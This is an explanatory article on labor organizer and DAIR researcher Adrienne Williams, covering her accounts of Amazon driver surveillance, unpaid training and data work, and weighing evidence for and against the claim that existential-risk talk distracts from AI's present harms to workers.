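# Adrienne Williams on worker exploitation and AI risk

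## Who is Adrienne Williams, and what does she say about AI risk?

Adrienne Williams is an American labor organizer and a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She taught junior high school in California, then drove a delivery van for an Amazon contractor, and she writes about how AI and workplace software affect the people who have to use them. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (October 2022), Williams, Miceli and Gebru argued that the idea of superintelligent machines "distracts us from the real risks to human lives" that come with making and using AI. The risks they meant fall mostly on workers: very low pay, constant monitoring, injuries on delivery routes, and trauma among people who screen violent videos for social media companies.

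That claim touches two fields that are often at odds. AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including from systems that act against their makers' intentions. Much of it concerns superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because some researchers fear that such a system would pose an existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Some people came to AI safety through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now, though many did not. People can also worry about extinction for the sake of those already alive.

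Williams works in AI ethics, which is research and advocacy on the social harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. She focuses on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time and score work and to discipline workers. The 2022 claim, now known as the distraction argument, is that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms.

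That argument fits DAIR well. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the institute a year after losing her job at Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team. DAIR's launch announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations among the institute's funders and promises research independent of the large technology companies. In it, Gebru says that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth" and that describing it as superhuman makes it seem inevitable and beyond anyone's control. She said this ten months before her essay with Williams came out, which bears on whose argument this is.

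### The school and the van

Williams trained as a graphic designer, could not make a living at it, and turned to substitute teaching. After six months she took a full-time job at Summit Public Schools, a network of charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run. Her accounts of Mark Zuckerberg's role in Summit vary. In 2020 she said he had created the network with Diane Tavenner, its longtime head. In a later article she wrote only that his philanthropic company, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, had created its online learning platform. The later account is safer, since Summit opened its first school in 2003, before Facebook existed.

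Her main complaint was about the platform. In *Housework of the Movement*, an interview for the magazine Convergence, she told Saba that her seventh and eighth graders spent five or six hours a day online and then had two more hours of online homework. She said they had neck pain, back pain and migraines, and that their eyesight was getting worse. Many who were not passing still got A's. She quit in 2019.

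She discussed the same subject in November 2024 on *Billionaires, Influencers, and Ed Tech* (Bender and Hanna, 2024), an episode of a podcast in which Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, criticize claims made for AI. Williams says Zuckerberg responded to protests against the platform by saying that schools were using it wrongly and that children should not be online for more than 90 minutes a day. She counters that she worked at an actual Summit school, where her pupils were online for five or six hours.

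On the podcast, she also explains what she means by surveillance in a school. Summit had its teachers mentor pupils, which she regards as a way to avoid hiring counselors, and expected them to type up what the pupils told them on school-issued computers. Pupils told her about sexual violence and abortions, and one girl's father was facing deportation. Williams feared that the company could hand such notes to the authorities, but she gave no instance of Summit doing so.

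Williams told Saba that when she started driving for Amazon, she saw "the same thing as the school but in a different package." She said both jobs involved surveillance, health and safety violations, and unpaid work. At Amazon, an app called Mentor scored drivers, and infractions led to unpaid homework. In the summer of 2020, she told Liberation News that her van could reach 122 degrees Fahrenheit with the air conditioning on, that an ambulance once had to take her away in the heat, and that the company provided one 12-ounce bottle of warm water for an 8-to-12-hour shift.

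Summit matches Amazon less closely than her phrase suggests. Amazon's drivers bore all three harms themselves, whereas at Summit the pupils bore the long hours on screen and most of the data collection, and teachers did the extra work. On the podcast, Williams did describe unpaid work in schools, but as a prediction about a new program. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative had just announced grants for "educator informed" AI tools, a phrase that she said "just screams, forced labor." She expected managers to have teachers help design a product during staff meetings, and someone else to sell it. She did not say how many hours or how much money unpaid work involved during her own time at Summit.

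In Williams's account, pupils and Amazon drivers are both captive groups. Pupils cannot easily leave a school, drivers cannot easily leave a job that pays the rent, and companies require both to use software that monitors them and keeps the data. She said on the podcast that the aim of such education technology is "to get as much data as possible". Nearly everything she has written since draws on this idea, which explains why an Amazon driver's complaint about working conditions became a complaint about AI.

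### From organizing to research

Williams began organizing in 2018, while she was still a teacher, according to DAIR's *Adrienne Williams* profile. At first she talked to unhappy parents. After she resigned, she took her case to reporters, the ACLU and the NAACP. By her account, both organizations agreed that she had a case but declined to help.

At Amazon she started by asking coworkers what they thought a fair wage would be. After the pandemic began, she met Chris Smalls, who later led the first successful union drive at an American Amazon warehouse, and she helped with the walkouts of May 2020. On June 19 that year she spoke at a dockworkers' shutdown of the port of Oakland. In the transcript, published by Spectre as *Passing the Whip to Bezos* (2020), she introduces herself as a founding member of the Bay Area Amazonians, a group of local Amazon workers. The speech is angrier and broader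 than her later work. She accused Summit of falsifying grades and illegally mining children's data, and said that government had never ended slavery but had "merely passed the whip to titans of industry". It was a rally speech, and she offered no documents to support the accusations, but it shows that she had combined Summit and Amazon into one argument more than two years before the essay with Gebru and Miceli.

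On August 1 the group drove in a caravan to the Amazon warehouse in San Leandro with a petition. They wanted Amazon to close the building for cleaning and give everyone there two weeks' paid leave to quarantine. Williams was still delivering packages at the time. She had told The Intercept in July, "I still don't know why I haven't been fired."

Williams has given specific reasons why organizing drivers is hard. Drivers of Amazon-branded vans work for contractors, which Amazon calls Delivery Service Partners (DSPs). They pass through the warehouse twice a day, to load and to sign out, and hardly meet the people who work inside. Once managers knew she was organizing, she could no longer sit in the break room without putting whoever she talked to at risk. She estimated that the workforce turned over every six months to a year, so a core group would form, quit and have to be rebuilt. She told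 Liberation News that she thinks Jeff Bezos designed the business this way with unions in mind. She is guessing at his motive, but the separation she describes would make organizing harder whatever the motive.

She left the job a month before Amazon made AI-equipped Netradyne cameras mandatory in the vans, and by October 2022 she was a researcher at DAIR. Her research is related to her earlier organizing. When Saba asked what would have helped her as an organizer, Williams named money first, then education for her coworkers about "why data is important, why surveillance is important". She also won a fellowship from Just Tech, a program of the Social Science Research Council. The council's *Adrienne Williams* page describes her plan to use interviews and focus groups with Amazon drivers to develop a calculator that would show each driver how much pay the company owed. The same concerns led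 to *Driven Down*, her largest study of the subject, which she wrote with Hanna and Sandra Barcenas.

### Who said what

Williams shares credit for the distraction argument with Milagros Miceli and Gebru, her co-authors on a 2022 essay in the magazine Noema. In the essay, they describe the experience each brings to it. Williams had driven for Amazon and worked under its automated quotas. Miceli had done research in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina with data workers, the people who produce, label or check data for AI systems. Gebru had faced retaliation for exposing harms of AI. Some passages are plainly Williams's, such as the one about drivers who buckled the seat belt behind their backs so that the monitoring system would register it as fastened. Nobody has said who wrote the sentence about distraction. Gebru is a reasonable guess because she had already been making a similar point, but all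 three signed the essay, so it is fair to hold Williams to it.

Williams and colleagues were writing a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Their examples of the distracting talk are films like *The Terminator* and news coverage of a Google engineer who believed a chatbot was sentient. The essay does not use the terms "existential risk" or "longtermism". They do dismiss the story of machines "going rogue and destroying humanity", so their argument applies to AI safety, but they respond to the Hollywood version of that story and do not discuss safety researchers' reasons for believing it could happen.

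Williams and Gebru were the guests when the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED devoted a program to the essay. The program's listing, *The Fight for “Ethical AI” and the Hidden Laborers Behind Artificial Intelligence*, introduces Gebru as the researcher whom Google pushed out and Williams as the former driver who had organized against unsafe conditions. Williams is often presented this way, as a witness alongside experts, which undersells her a little because she is the essay's first author.

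*Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) gives the subject one sentence: "Many speak of the inevitable crisis that AI will bring." Others, it says, treat AI as a messiah, and both camps leave out that people make it. Williams and Miceli argue that any harm from AI, "present or future", comes from deliberate human decisions by companies seeking profit and power. This claim differs from the one in Noema, because it leaves room for grave future harm and is about who would be to blame for it. Quite a few people in AI safety would agree with at least part of this, since they also think companies are choosing to run the risk, but they would object to "deliberate" because they fear an accident that nobody intends. The rest of the essay is about unpaid and hidden labor.

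Williams does not discuss existential risk in the articles she wrote alone. In *Zombie Trainers and a New Era of Forced Labor*, she coins the term "zombie trainers" for people whose activity trains AI systems without their knowledge or pay. She includes drivers, schoolchildren, prisoners and refugees, and argues that the practice is forced labor by fraud and already illegal. Newsweek ran the same piece as an opinion column. She mentions OpenAI and Anthropic in its first line, but only because they are running short of data.

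Her other solo article, *What Senator Cory Booker gets wrong about Black people and AI* in Visible Magazine, responds to the senator's call to include Black people in the AI revolution. She writes that they are already at the center of it, as the people police, prisons and schools watch most closely. She wants a federal body to test and approve AI systems before release, as is done with medicines. The article wrongly puts the Black share of the US prison population at 75 percent, when it is about a third. Her point holds because Black Americans are heavily overrepresented in prison even at the correct figure, but she is a better source on what she has seen than on national statistics.

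The closest Williams comes in conversation to discussing human extinction from AI is in the 2024 podcast, when Bender raises it. Bender was paraphrasing a talk by Sal Khan, the founder of the online teaching site Khan Academy: some people are excited about AI, some think it will kill us all, and so we must fight for the good uses. Williams did not respond to the point about AI killing us all. She said rules should keep a product out of use until most of its uses are good. Convergence's *Adrienne Williams* biography lists similarly practical aims: regulating AI and monopolies, and ending exploitation, forced labor and poverty in vulnerable communities.

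Williams has endorsed the distraction argument once in print, with co-authors. The argument is consistent with the rest of her work, which is about other subjects. Gebru has gone much further in criticizing longtermism, notably in the critique of what she and Émile Torres call TESCREAL, which Williams did not co-write.

### What "central" means

Williams and colleagues complain that labor exploitation "is not central" to discussion of ethical AI, and say that stopping it should be "at the heart" of the field. They do not argue that exploitation is the worst harm AI does, though it would be natural to read them that way. They do not compare how many people it hurts, or how badly, with the harm from biased algorithms or police surveillance, let alone with a small chance of extinction.

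Williams and her co-authors are addressing their own colleagues. They write that AI ethics researchers have mostly worked on removing bias from data and making models fair and transparent, and have neglected the people who label the data. They want the field to make labor central to its agenda because, they argue, cheap labor is what allows companies to spread harmful systems so fast. If companies could not exploit workers "from Kenya to the U.S.", their own market calculations would slow them down. On this view, better pay and stronger unions would also reduce the other harms, including harms to people who never labeled an image or delivered a parcel.

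The claim that labor costs set the pace of deployment is more interesting than a ranking of risks. It is also easier to test, since one can ask how much of the cost of an AI system goes to low-paid work and whether higher wages would delay deployment. Someone could accept this claim, and agree that labor should be at the heart of AI ethics, and still think extinction is the larger danger. Only the essay's phrase "real risks" conflicts with that position, because it implies that existential risks are imaginary. The essay's only support for that implication is its statement that superintelligent machines are "far from reality".

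## What harms to workers does she describe, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of the harms Williams describes can happen on an ordinary shift in an Amazon van. About a quarter of a million people in the United States drive for Amazon, according to *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026). The driver starts the shift by logging in on a phone with a face scan. An app then lays out the day's route, package by package, and a Netradyne camera on the windshield monitors the driver in the cab.

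Drivers work for a DSP, but Amazon makes most of the decisions. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) draws on thousands of pages of company records from a federal labor case. According to those records, Amazon signs off on every hire, assigns the packages and routes, ranks each DSP's drivers against one another and can bar a driver from delivering its packages. Amazon also pays a DSP less when its ratings fall. Johnathon Ervin, who ran a DSP in Palmdale, California, testified that his rate per package would drop if Amazon rated his company "fantastic" rather than "fantastic-plus". Tying pay to ratings gives DSP managers a reason to act on a driver's bad score even when they think the score is wrong.

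Two systems assess how workers drive. Mentor uses GPS and penalizes hard braking, aggressive turns and speeding. Netradyne cameras flag behavior such as running a red light or looking away from the road. Wilkins reports in *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire*, a detailed account of *Driven Down*, that drivers flagged by these systems risk having to train on their own time, losing hours or being dismissed.

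One driver in that study, Pablo (a pseudonym), met a semi truck coming toward him in his own lane and guessed that the trucker had fallen asleep. Pablo braked hard, and the truck swerved out of his way and rolled over. His DSP immediately texted him a reprimand. The camera footage cleared him, but Mentor still cut his score from 850 to about 650, and his manager did not know how to restore it. Pablo told the researchers that "next time I'm just gonna crash to keep my score".

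GPS can register a sudden stop but not the truck that caused it. Another driver, Madeline, said that drivers had to slam on the brakes at a yellow light, whatever was behind them, because Netradyne penalizes running a red light. But Mentor penalizes hard braking, so a driver who brakes hard to avoid a Netradyne penalty risks one from Mentor.

A third driver, Johnny, said he lost his job after the seat-belt sensors failed across his DSP's vans and logged seven violations against him while he was wearing his belt. Amazon might reasonably doubt his account, since Williams and her co-authors have described drivers who buckled the belt behind their backs. But Johnny said his DSP had already told Amazon the sensors were faulty.

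Williams, Hanna and Barcenas based *Driven Down* on in-depth interviews and Williams's own time as a driver, according to Muldowney and Hanna (2025) in *How Amazon Is Laying Off Some Workers While Spying on Others*. Pablo's story, if true, exposes a flaw in Mentor even if it happened only once. Interviews like his are useful for learning how a penalty works but not how often it happens, because drivers with a grievance are probably more likely to talk. Outsiders also cannot easily check accounts given under false names. *Driven Down* also found that the apps make the roads less safe by leading drivers to rush and skip breaks. That may be right, but establishing it would require comparing crashes in vans with and without the apps.

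The study makes five recommendations:

- Hold Amazon directly accountable for the drivers.
- Sharply curtail surveillance.
- Have people check the routes, or plan them.
- Let drivers report dangerous customers without penalty, and stop delivering to those customers.
- Have people review customers' complaints, which algorithms now turn into penalties.

None of these, as Wilkins lists them, is a right to have a person correct a wrong Mentor score, which is what Pablo needed.

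Amazon says such a remedy exists. It told Eidelson that DSPs and drivers can dispute any item they consider inaccurate. The share of disputes that drivers win would show whether the remedy works. Amazon also said that a limited number of trained staff review camera footage, only after a specific safety event, and that drivers can turn the cameras off during breaks. It denies setting fixed quotas and says most routes finish on time or early. When Williams criticized Mentor in 2020, Amazon told The Intercept that it required the app only on delivery devices, not on workers' own phones. That reply does not address the unpaid homework.

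Amazon also maintains that DSP owners have full control over their operations. In September 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces union rights, issued a complaint arguing that Amazon was legally also an employer of Ervin's drivers. In April 2026, under a new general counsel who had once represented Amazon, the agency moved to settle. Amazon would give the drivers two weeks' pay and admit nothing, and there would be no finding that it was their employer. A judge backed the deal in May, and the Teamsters union appealed. The evidence of Amazon's control is unusually detailed, but the case has not established whether that control makes Amazon the drivers' legal employer.

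### Unpaid work

Williams and Miceli call the homework that follows a Mentor infraction a form of wage theft, which means failing to pay workers for work they have done. A slide in DAIR's *Worker surveillance and wage theft* lists wage theft of $2,500 to $2,600 for stand-up meetings, the briefings before a shift, and $1,875 to $7,800 for Mentor. The slide does not include the period, the hourly wage or the number of shifts.

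The figures appear to be based on a year of full-time work. Half an hour unpaid on each of 250 shifts comes to 125 hours, which at $20 an hour is $2,500. With 260 shifts, or five a week without a holiday, it is $2,600. On the same assumptions, the low figure for Mentor works out to about 22 minutes of homework per shift, and the high figure works out to an hour and a half.

It is hard to believe that a typical driver does an hour and a half of homework after every shift, because drivers get homework after infractions. One required training video in the Palmdale case lasted five minutes. At $20 an hour, five minutes on each of 250 shifts would be worth about $417. But Deion Steppes, the driver who had not completed that video, testified that Amazon took him off the road over it, that he struggled for days to log in and watch it, and that he then went weeks without pay while waiting for Amazon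 to reactivate him. At the same hourly rate, each 40-hour week without work would have cost him $800. Lockouts like this may matter more than the homework, and DAIR's two estimates do not cover them.

US wage law favors Williams on the homework. Under federal rules, an employer can leave training unpaid only if it is voluntary, outside working hours and unrelated to the job, and if the worker does no other work during it. Homework that drivers must do to keep their jobs isn't voluntary, so it must be paid. If it pushes a driver's week past 40 hours, the employer usually owes time and a half, which would turn $2,500 into $3,750. The stand-up meetings are plainly work too, since Amazon gave DSPs talking points and told them to leave time for Amazon's own presentations. Whether the meetings are unpaid depends on when each DSP starts counting drivers' hours. Mentor's logs and the DSPs' payrolls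 could show how many drivers do homework, for how long, and who pays for it.

Other drivers have sued over a different kind of unpaid time. Axios' *Delivery drivers sue Amazon for wage theft — again* (2022) describes a class action in Washington State alleging that Amazon and its contractors failed to provide rest and meal breaks and did not pay drivers for them. The suit supports the view that unpaid time is a common grievance, but its claims are allegations and have little to do with software.

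### Pay, monitoring and injuries

The best evidence from outside DAIR is a survey by the Shift Project at Harvard. Schneider, Weil and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Drives Low Wages*, compared 9,180 warehouse workers and drivers at three companies, whom the project had recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Their results for drivers were:

| Company | Drivers surveyed | Average hourly pay | Report heavy monitoring of work quality |
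| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 279 | $19 | 75% |
| FedEx | 1,359 | $25 | 55% |
| UPS | 1,659 | $35 | 60% |

Much of the pay gap reflects seniority. New drivers earned about $17 an hour at Amazon and $21 at UPS, but pay at UPS approached $40 after nine years, while at Amazon it hardly rose. More than half of the UPS drivers had worked there for at least ten years, while 46 percent of the Amazon drivers had been there for less than a year. Many Amazon drivers would therefore never work the 250 shifts that DAIR's estimates seem to assume. Pay has also risen since the survey. In 2025 Amazon announced funding that it expected to raise DSP drivers' average pay to nearly $23 an hour, roughly where full-time pay at UPS starts.

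The survey supports Williams on monitoring, though the table shows that most UPS and FedEx drivers also report heavy monitoring. The gap between Amazon and the other two companies is wider on speed. About 60 percent of Amazon's drivers had a leaderboard at work, twice the share at FedEx, and about 60 percent got automated feedback on their speed at least once a week.

With only 279 Amazon drivers, these percentages would be uncertain by up to six points even in a random sample, and these drivers were recruited through an advertisement. The group also mixes DSP employees with Amazon Flex drivers, gig workers who use their own cars. The survey did not measure unpaid homework, so it cannot test the wage-theft claim. Its authors are also not neutral about Amazon. David Weil ran federal wage enforcement under President Obama, Julie Su was acting labor secretary, and their report openly criticizes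 Amazon's model. Still, they gathered their data independently of DAIR, and their findings were similar.

The survey complicates Williams's case because Amazon's warehouse workers, whom the company employs directly, reported about as much tracking as its drivers but better conditions. Sixty percent of warehouse workers had paid sick leave, against 40 percent of drivers, and half as many had recently had a shift canceled by their employer. Drivers also had far higher rates of hardship, with 26 percent having gone hungry in the past month because they could not afford food. Subcontracting seems to explain much of the drivers' insecurity and lack of protections. Hanna argues that Amazon's technology is "central to keeping control" over people it does not employ. If so, the software helps make the subcontracting possible, but removing the cameras would not by itself give more drivers paid sick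 leave.

The injury figures are harder to compare. *The Worst Mile* (2022), from a coalition of unions called the Strategic Organizing Center, put the rate for DSP drivers in 2021 at about one injury for every five full-time workers, nearly 40 percent higher than the year before. According to The Verge, that figure covered only about a tenth of DSPs. Amazon was introducing the Netradyne cameras that year, but it was also delivering far more packages because of the pandemic, so the rise is weak evidence about the cameras' effect. The New York City Comptroller found 9.2 injuries per 100 employees at DSPs in 2023 and 2024. That is about half the earlier rate, but the two figures cover different places and firms, so the difference does not show that the job became safer.

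Amazon, by contrast, reports that its worldwide recordable injury rate has fallen by 43 percent over six years and by 14 percent in the latest year. According to *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a union report from the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was nearly twice that of other warehouse companies. Both can be true, since a rate can fall a long way and remain high. Neither figure is much evidence about the drivers Williams describes, because the union figure mostly concerns warehouses and Amazon has left DSP drivers out of its public rates.

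### Zombie trainers

Williams's most original claim is that drivers do a second job without knowing it. She argues that the cameras on the vans film every road and building they pass, that companies need such footage to build 3D maps for driverless cars, and that the consent forms drivers sign do not mention this. She adds that carmakers have held back from making such maps themselves because of the cost of surveyors and camera cars. She reasons that if a company would otherwise have to pay someone to collect the data, collecting it is a job.

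In her solo article, Williams treats it as settled that footage from Amazon's drivers feeds maps for driverless cars. Only part of this is on record. David Julian, a co-founder of Netradyne, has said that the company captured 500 million miles of driving video and mapped more American roads in 3D than anyone had before. But Netradyne announced that figure in early 2020, about a year before Amazon put the cameras in its vans, so those miles came from other fleets. The link to Amazon's drivers is an inference, and Williams and Miceli were more careful about it in 2023, when they wrote that Netradyne "is suspected" of using the footage this way. Williams also says in the solo article that Hyundai became Netradyne's partner to avoid paying wages, which is a guess about motive.

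A more recent case at Amazon is better documented. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out*, reports that drivers' new camera glasses take a picture every few seconds and that the pictures feed Wellspring, Amazon's AI system for mapping neighborhoods. Amazon wants 5,000 drivers wearing the glasses by the end of 2026 and more than 20,000 a year later. It says that wearing them is voluntary and that it uses the data only to improve delivery. The drivers are helping to build an AI system, apparently without extra pay. However, the term "zombies" fits them less well, because Amazon announced the glasses publicly and the drivers know they are wearing cameras.

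The legal claim that this is "forced labor by way of fraud" goes too far. The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labor as work that someone exacts under threat of a penalty and that the worker has not offered voluntarily. Williams's account partly supports the claim that the work was not voluntary, because a person deceived about the work has not freely agreed to it. As evidence of a penalty, she points out that drivers had to sign the consent forms or lose their jobs. Dismissal from a job that one is free to leave generally does not count as such a penalty, though the threat puts more pressure on someone with no other way to pay the rent.

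US law is less favorable to her. The federal forced-labor statute covers work obtained through force, threats of serious harm or abuse of the legal process. Serious harm can be financial, but fraud alone is not one of the listed means. The federal definition of human trafficking does include using force, fraud or coercion in order to put someone into servitude. Williams cites guidelines from Homeland Security, which uses that definition, so her phrase may come from there.

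It is also unclear whether filming a road is work at all. Williams expects companies to reply that drivers are already paid for their jobs, and for the cameras this seems a good reply, since recording takes no extra time or effort from the driver. The footage may be worth a lot of money, and drivers could fairly ask for a share or for the right to refuse, but those are claims about data and consent. Homework is different because it takes up a driver's evening. Some routes may be different too. Several drivers told Eidelson that managers made them follow senseless routes exactly, to help the algorithm learn, but Amazon says drivers do not have to follow its suggested order. If the drivers are right, they did extra work to train software, although they knew about it and were presumably on the clock.

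In their 2023 essay, Williams and Miceli argue that nearly everyone online does unpaid labor. Their examples include solving a reCAPTCHA, the puzzle that separates people from bots, and rating an answer from ChatGPT. They concede that people using technology for fun can look like willing participants, and they raise the question of forced labor only for captive groups such as employees, students and refugees. That distinction is sensible, but it makes their argument depend on how captive each group is. A pupil who must use a school's software has less choice than a driver, and children's privacy laws probably fit the pupil's case better than forced labor laws.

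### Data workers

The same essay describes people who knowingly train AI for very little pay. Workers in Kenya received less than $2 an hour for helping to make ChatGPT safe to use, while contractors in the United States got $15 for what Williams and Miceli call similar tasks. Those rates predate the essay, which came out in September 2023. Prices are lower in Kenya, so the gap in purchasing power was smaller than the gap in pay. Williams and Miceli reject this as a defense of the lower rate and say that pay should depend on the nature of the work and the value it produces. The nature of the work is their stronger point, because the Kenyan workers had to sort through material about child sexual abuse, murder and torture.

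They also argue that companies pass off human work as AI. In their clearest example, workers in Madagascar watched video day and night from security cameras that supposedly relied on an algorithm. They also cite an investment firm's survey of 2,830 European AI start-ups, 40 percent of which showed no evidence of using AI. This is weaker evidence, because a start-up without AI may be running ordinary software rather than relying on hidden workers.

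By 2025 some of this work paid better but was no more secure. That September, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over working conditions. Direct employees of the contracting firm GlobalLogic had earned $28 to $32 an hour, while workers hired through other agencies had earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and were responsible for working conditions, much as Amazon says of its DSPs. Amazon's glasses also create this kind of work, since people review drivers' pictures after software has blurred the faces and license plates.

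## Does talk of superintelligence draw attention away from workers?

Williams and colleagues never set out the distraction argument in one place, but their 2022 essay contains these steps:

1. People's attention is limited.
2. Stories about sentient or superintelligent machines take up some of it.
3. Companies therefore face less blame for how they treat the workers behind their AI systems.
4. So researchers and journalists should put labor first, and journalists should stop presenting AI as fully autonomous.

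Williams and colleagues assume that attention is limited. As evidence that stories about machines absorb it, they point out that the Google engineer's claim about a sentient chatbot reached Stephen Colbert's millions of viewers. This is good evidence that the story was popular, but not that viewers would otherwise have watched a segment about data labelers.

The word "distraction" also covers at least three claims: that the public worries less about present harms, that money and lawmakers' time go elsewhere, and that AI companies benefit. One can be true without the others. Foundations could move their grants to research on extinction while the public went on worrying about jobs, and companies could profit from sounding powerful even if nobody lost interest in labor.

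### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the survey site Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They put their hypotheses on record in advance.

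Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The existential-risk headlines had these effects:

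| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
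| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | No (p = 0.051) |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and a few would look significant by chance. After the correction, headlines about extinction made people more worried about existential harm but did not reliably make them less worried about immediate harm. In May, participants did rate the impact of immediate harms lower, as the distraction argument predicts. That result only just missed significance, but the larger June study did not reproduce it. In June, every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

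This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about newsrooms and legislatures. Participants could give high ratings to everything, but a front page or a committee's calendar has room for only a few subjects. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor stand-in for years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

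Applying the result to Williams raises a further problem. The immediate harms that worried participants most were ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses. Someone can fear losing a job to AI without having heard of Mentor or of data workers in Kenya, so other present harms could be drawing attention away from labor exploitation.

The evidence about newsrooms is mostly testimony, and some of it counts against the idea that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from workers. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers, many of them in AI safety, that people in the media make fun of anyone who believes in existential risk. She also said that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. This is one journalist's impression,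 and a newsroom can mock a subject while still covering it heavily.

### Money and laws

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, took the most careful early look at funding. In 2023 he checked whether a burst of publicity about extinction that spring had hurt groups working on present harms. He found that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that funders were still supporting AI ethics organizations. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on these findings.

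The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising its yearly support from about $333,000 to $550,000. Grunewald did find one sign of existential risk crowding out other concerns at Britain's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to it. He considered each piece of his evidence weak. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so August 2023 was early to look for an effect, and DAIR might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

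Foundations have continued to fund work on AI's present harms. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a program that has labor among its priorities. Sun said in 2026 that there were too few organizations and solutions to fund for the amount philanthropists wanted to spend on AI. If she is right, labor groups that struggle to win grants probably do so for reasons other than competition from AI safety.

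Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, are major funders of AI safety. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, told Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, that effective altruists were also pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. This kind of political influence would not show up in Grunewald's figures.

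Lawmakers' time is scarcer than grant money, and California's record on how it is used is mixed. In 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models and signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. His decisions in the fall of 2025 were much closer to what Williams would fear. He signed a law that requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire workers. But Newsom said he objected to the bill because it was too broad, and business groups had fought it, so less talk of superintelligence probably would not have saved it.

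Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry by September 2026, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), so the two sides have had little legislation to compete over. Bender and Hanna complain that Senator Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine AI forums in 2023 to existential risk, though he also devoted one to the workforce.

### Do companies benefit?

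Hanna and Bender have pressed this claim hard. In 2023 they wrote in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Swoboda and colleagues turn charges like this into a formal argument, which they draw from Gebru and other public critics and not from the essay with Williams. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

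- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and push for self-regulation.
- Companies get to frame the debate around the future.
- Politicians write laws for future AI.

A second premise then says that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment boom and the fear. They say executives would be prominent anyway because of their money and power. They add that industries such as tobacco have usually played down risks, and that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one danger of AI might increase attention to the others. They concede there could be some distraction but call the argument's claims "largely unsupported".

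Several of these replies are plausible guesses more than findings, and one of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Still, companies' behavior since then mostly fits their view. If talk of extinction attracted capital, a company about to sell shares would want plenty of it. But Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger very seriously and may be quick to spot an omission, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's filing for its stock market listing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down.

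Sun's account is more mixed. She said AI companies spent their early years marketing themselves to investors and researchers, and that some executives may have feigned concern about safety because the best researchers cared about it. Now the public holds the companies' warnings about safety against them. The warnings did help the companies, mainly by attracting talent, but nothing she said suggests that they drew attention away from how the companies treat data workers.

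The distraction argument also depends on a premise that no survey could establish, that the danger from superintelligence is remote. Williams and colleagues assert this without defending it. People call something a distraction when they think it matters less than what it displaces, so anyone who saw a real chance of superintelligence killing everyone would say it deserved the attention. Grunewald came to think that the two camps should argue about the size of the risks instead, because agreeing on that would settle the dispute over distraction.

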